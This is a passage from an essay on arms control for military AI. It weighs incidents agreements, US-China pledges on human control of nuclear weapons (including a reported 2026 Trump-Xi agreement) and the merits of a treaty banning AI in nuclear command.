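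The last measure might not cover the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz and Scharre would exempt weapons that travel one way, such as missiles and ordinary torpedoes. They thought Poseidon might count as an uncrewed launch platform, depending on its design, but they found the available details "murky."

The advantage of the incidents agreement over inspection is that other states can see whether a drone keeps its distance from a ship without knowing anything about its code. Lamberth and Scharre also recommend it as an early area for cooperation. The agreement would work less well underwater, where a state may not detect a violation. Similar agreements have had mixed results. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the border clashes of 2020, but soldiers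 on both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

There was at least some Chinese interest in such an agreement. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI. He too used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

Governments have so far preferred broad statements to detailed rules. In February 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By the end of 2024 more than fifty governments had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Lamberth and Scharre thought such American statements could influence what other states consider acceptable but not constrain them.

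In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an understanding the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already reached. This fits the idea that unofficial talks can prepare the way for official ones, but does not prove that the experts influenced their leaders. The statement was probably a small concession for both leaders. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear review, and Horowitz and Scharre expected most states to sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did. Kahl would add a more demanding promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems.

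After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent described a much wider commitment, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account of the agreement.

The scope of the agreement is unclear. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as applying to "major" military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The limit to major decisions matters in a case like the torpedo, whose change of course would hardly count as major until another state mistook it for an attack. The word "involved" is also vague. Sun warns that in many systems supposedly under human control, a person only gives formal approval and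 has little real chance to intervene. Until the two governments explain what they agreed to, the narrower statement from 2024 is the stronger norm.

### The case for and against a treaty

Some critics think AI is unsuited to arms control. Dodge and Hochberg object that it is too important to national power, and even people who favor some limits accept part of this argument. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century agreement not to industrialize. They find that states rarely give up weapons of high military value, and many armed forces expect AI to be decisive. Horowitz and Scharre add that a state that held back because it trusted a code of conduct could suffer if others cheated. These objections apply less to notifications and crisis links, which do not require states to give up a capability.

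Others want binding rules, at least for the most dangerous uses. Sun argues that humans must control or closely supervise AI in nuclear command, and that the major powers should agree on uses that are off limits. He sees confidence-building measures as a step toward international legal instruments, much as Rose saw his proposals for China.

A treaty limited to nuclear command would have some advantages. Lamberth and Scharre find that simple, complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and that agreements are easier when fewer countries need to join. Only the nuclear-armed states would need to join this one. It may also be easier to ban something before armed forces rely on it. Some American officers have supported restraint. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, said he strongly favored using AI in the military,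 but not in nuclear command and control.

But such a treaty would have to define what it banned. A ban on automatic launch would be fairly clear, but AI could also influence the decision earlier, by analyzing signs of an attack. Horowitz and Scharre are wary of this use because there is almost no data from real nuclear attacks to train a system on, and people tend to trust machines too much. An officer with full authority over a launch could still act on a false warning. A wider ban would address that danger but also forbid tools that might help officers recognize a false alarm.

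Verification would be very difficult in either case. Lamberth and Scharre cite nuclear command as one use that an adversary probably could not observe. They find that a treaty's legal status matters less than each side's fear that the other will respond in kind, and a state cannot respond to a violation it does not see. Some states may also want automation. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state without such a system might feel more pressure to strike first, or to launch on a false alarm.

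Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also offer the best answer to the verification problem. A government that wants humans to control its own nuclear weapons has reason to keep them in control whatever its rivals do, so secret cheating by others would harm it relatively little. This makes a ban on automatic launch more realistic than most AI arms control. It also means a political pledge could achieve most of what a treaty would, though a treaty might make it harder for a later government to change course. Neither would stop a torpedo from straying after a human had launched it. A treaty limiting the torpedoes would be more useful for that, and inspectors could count them.
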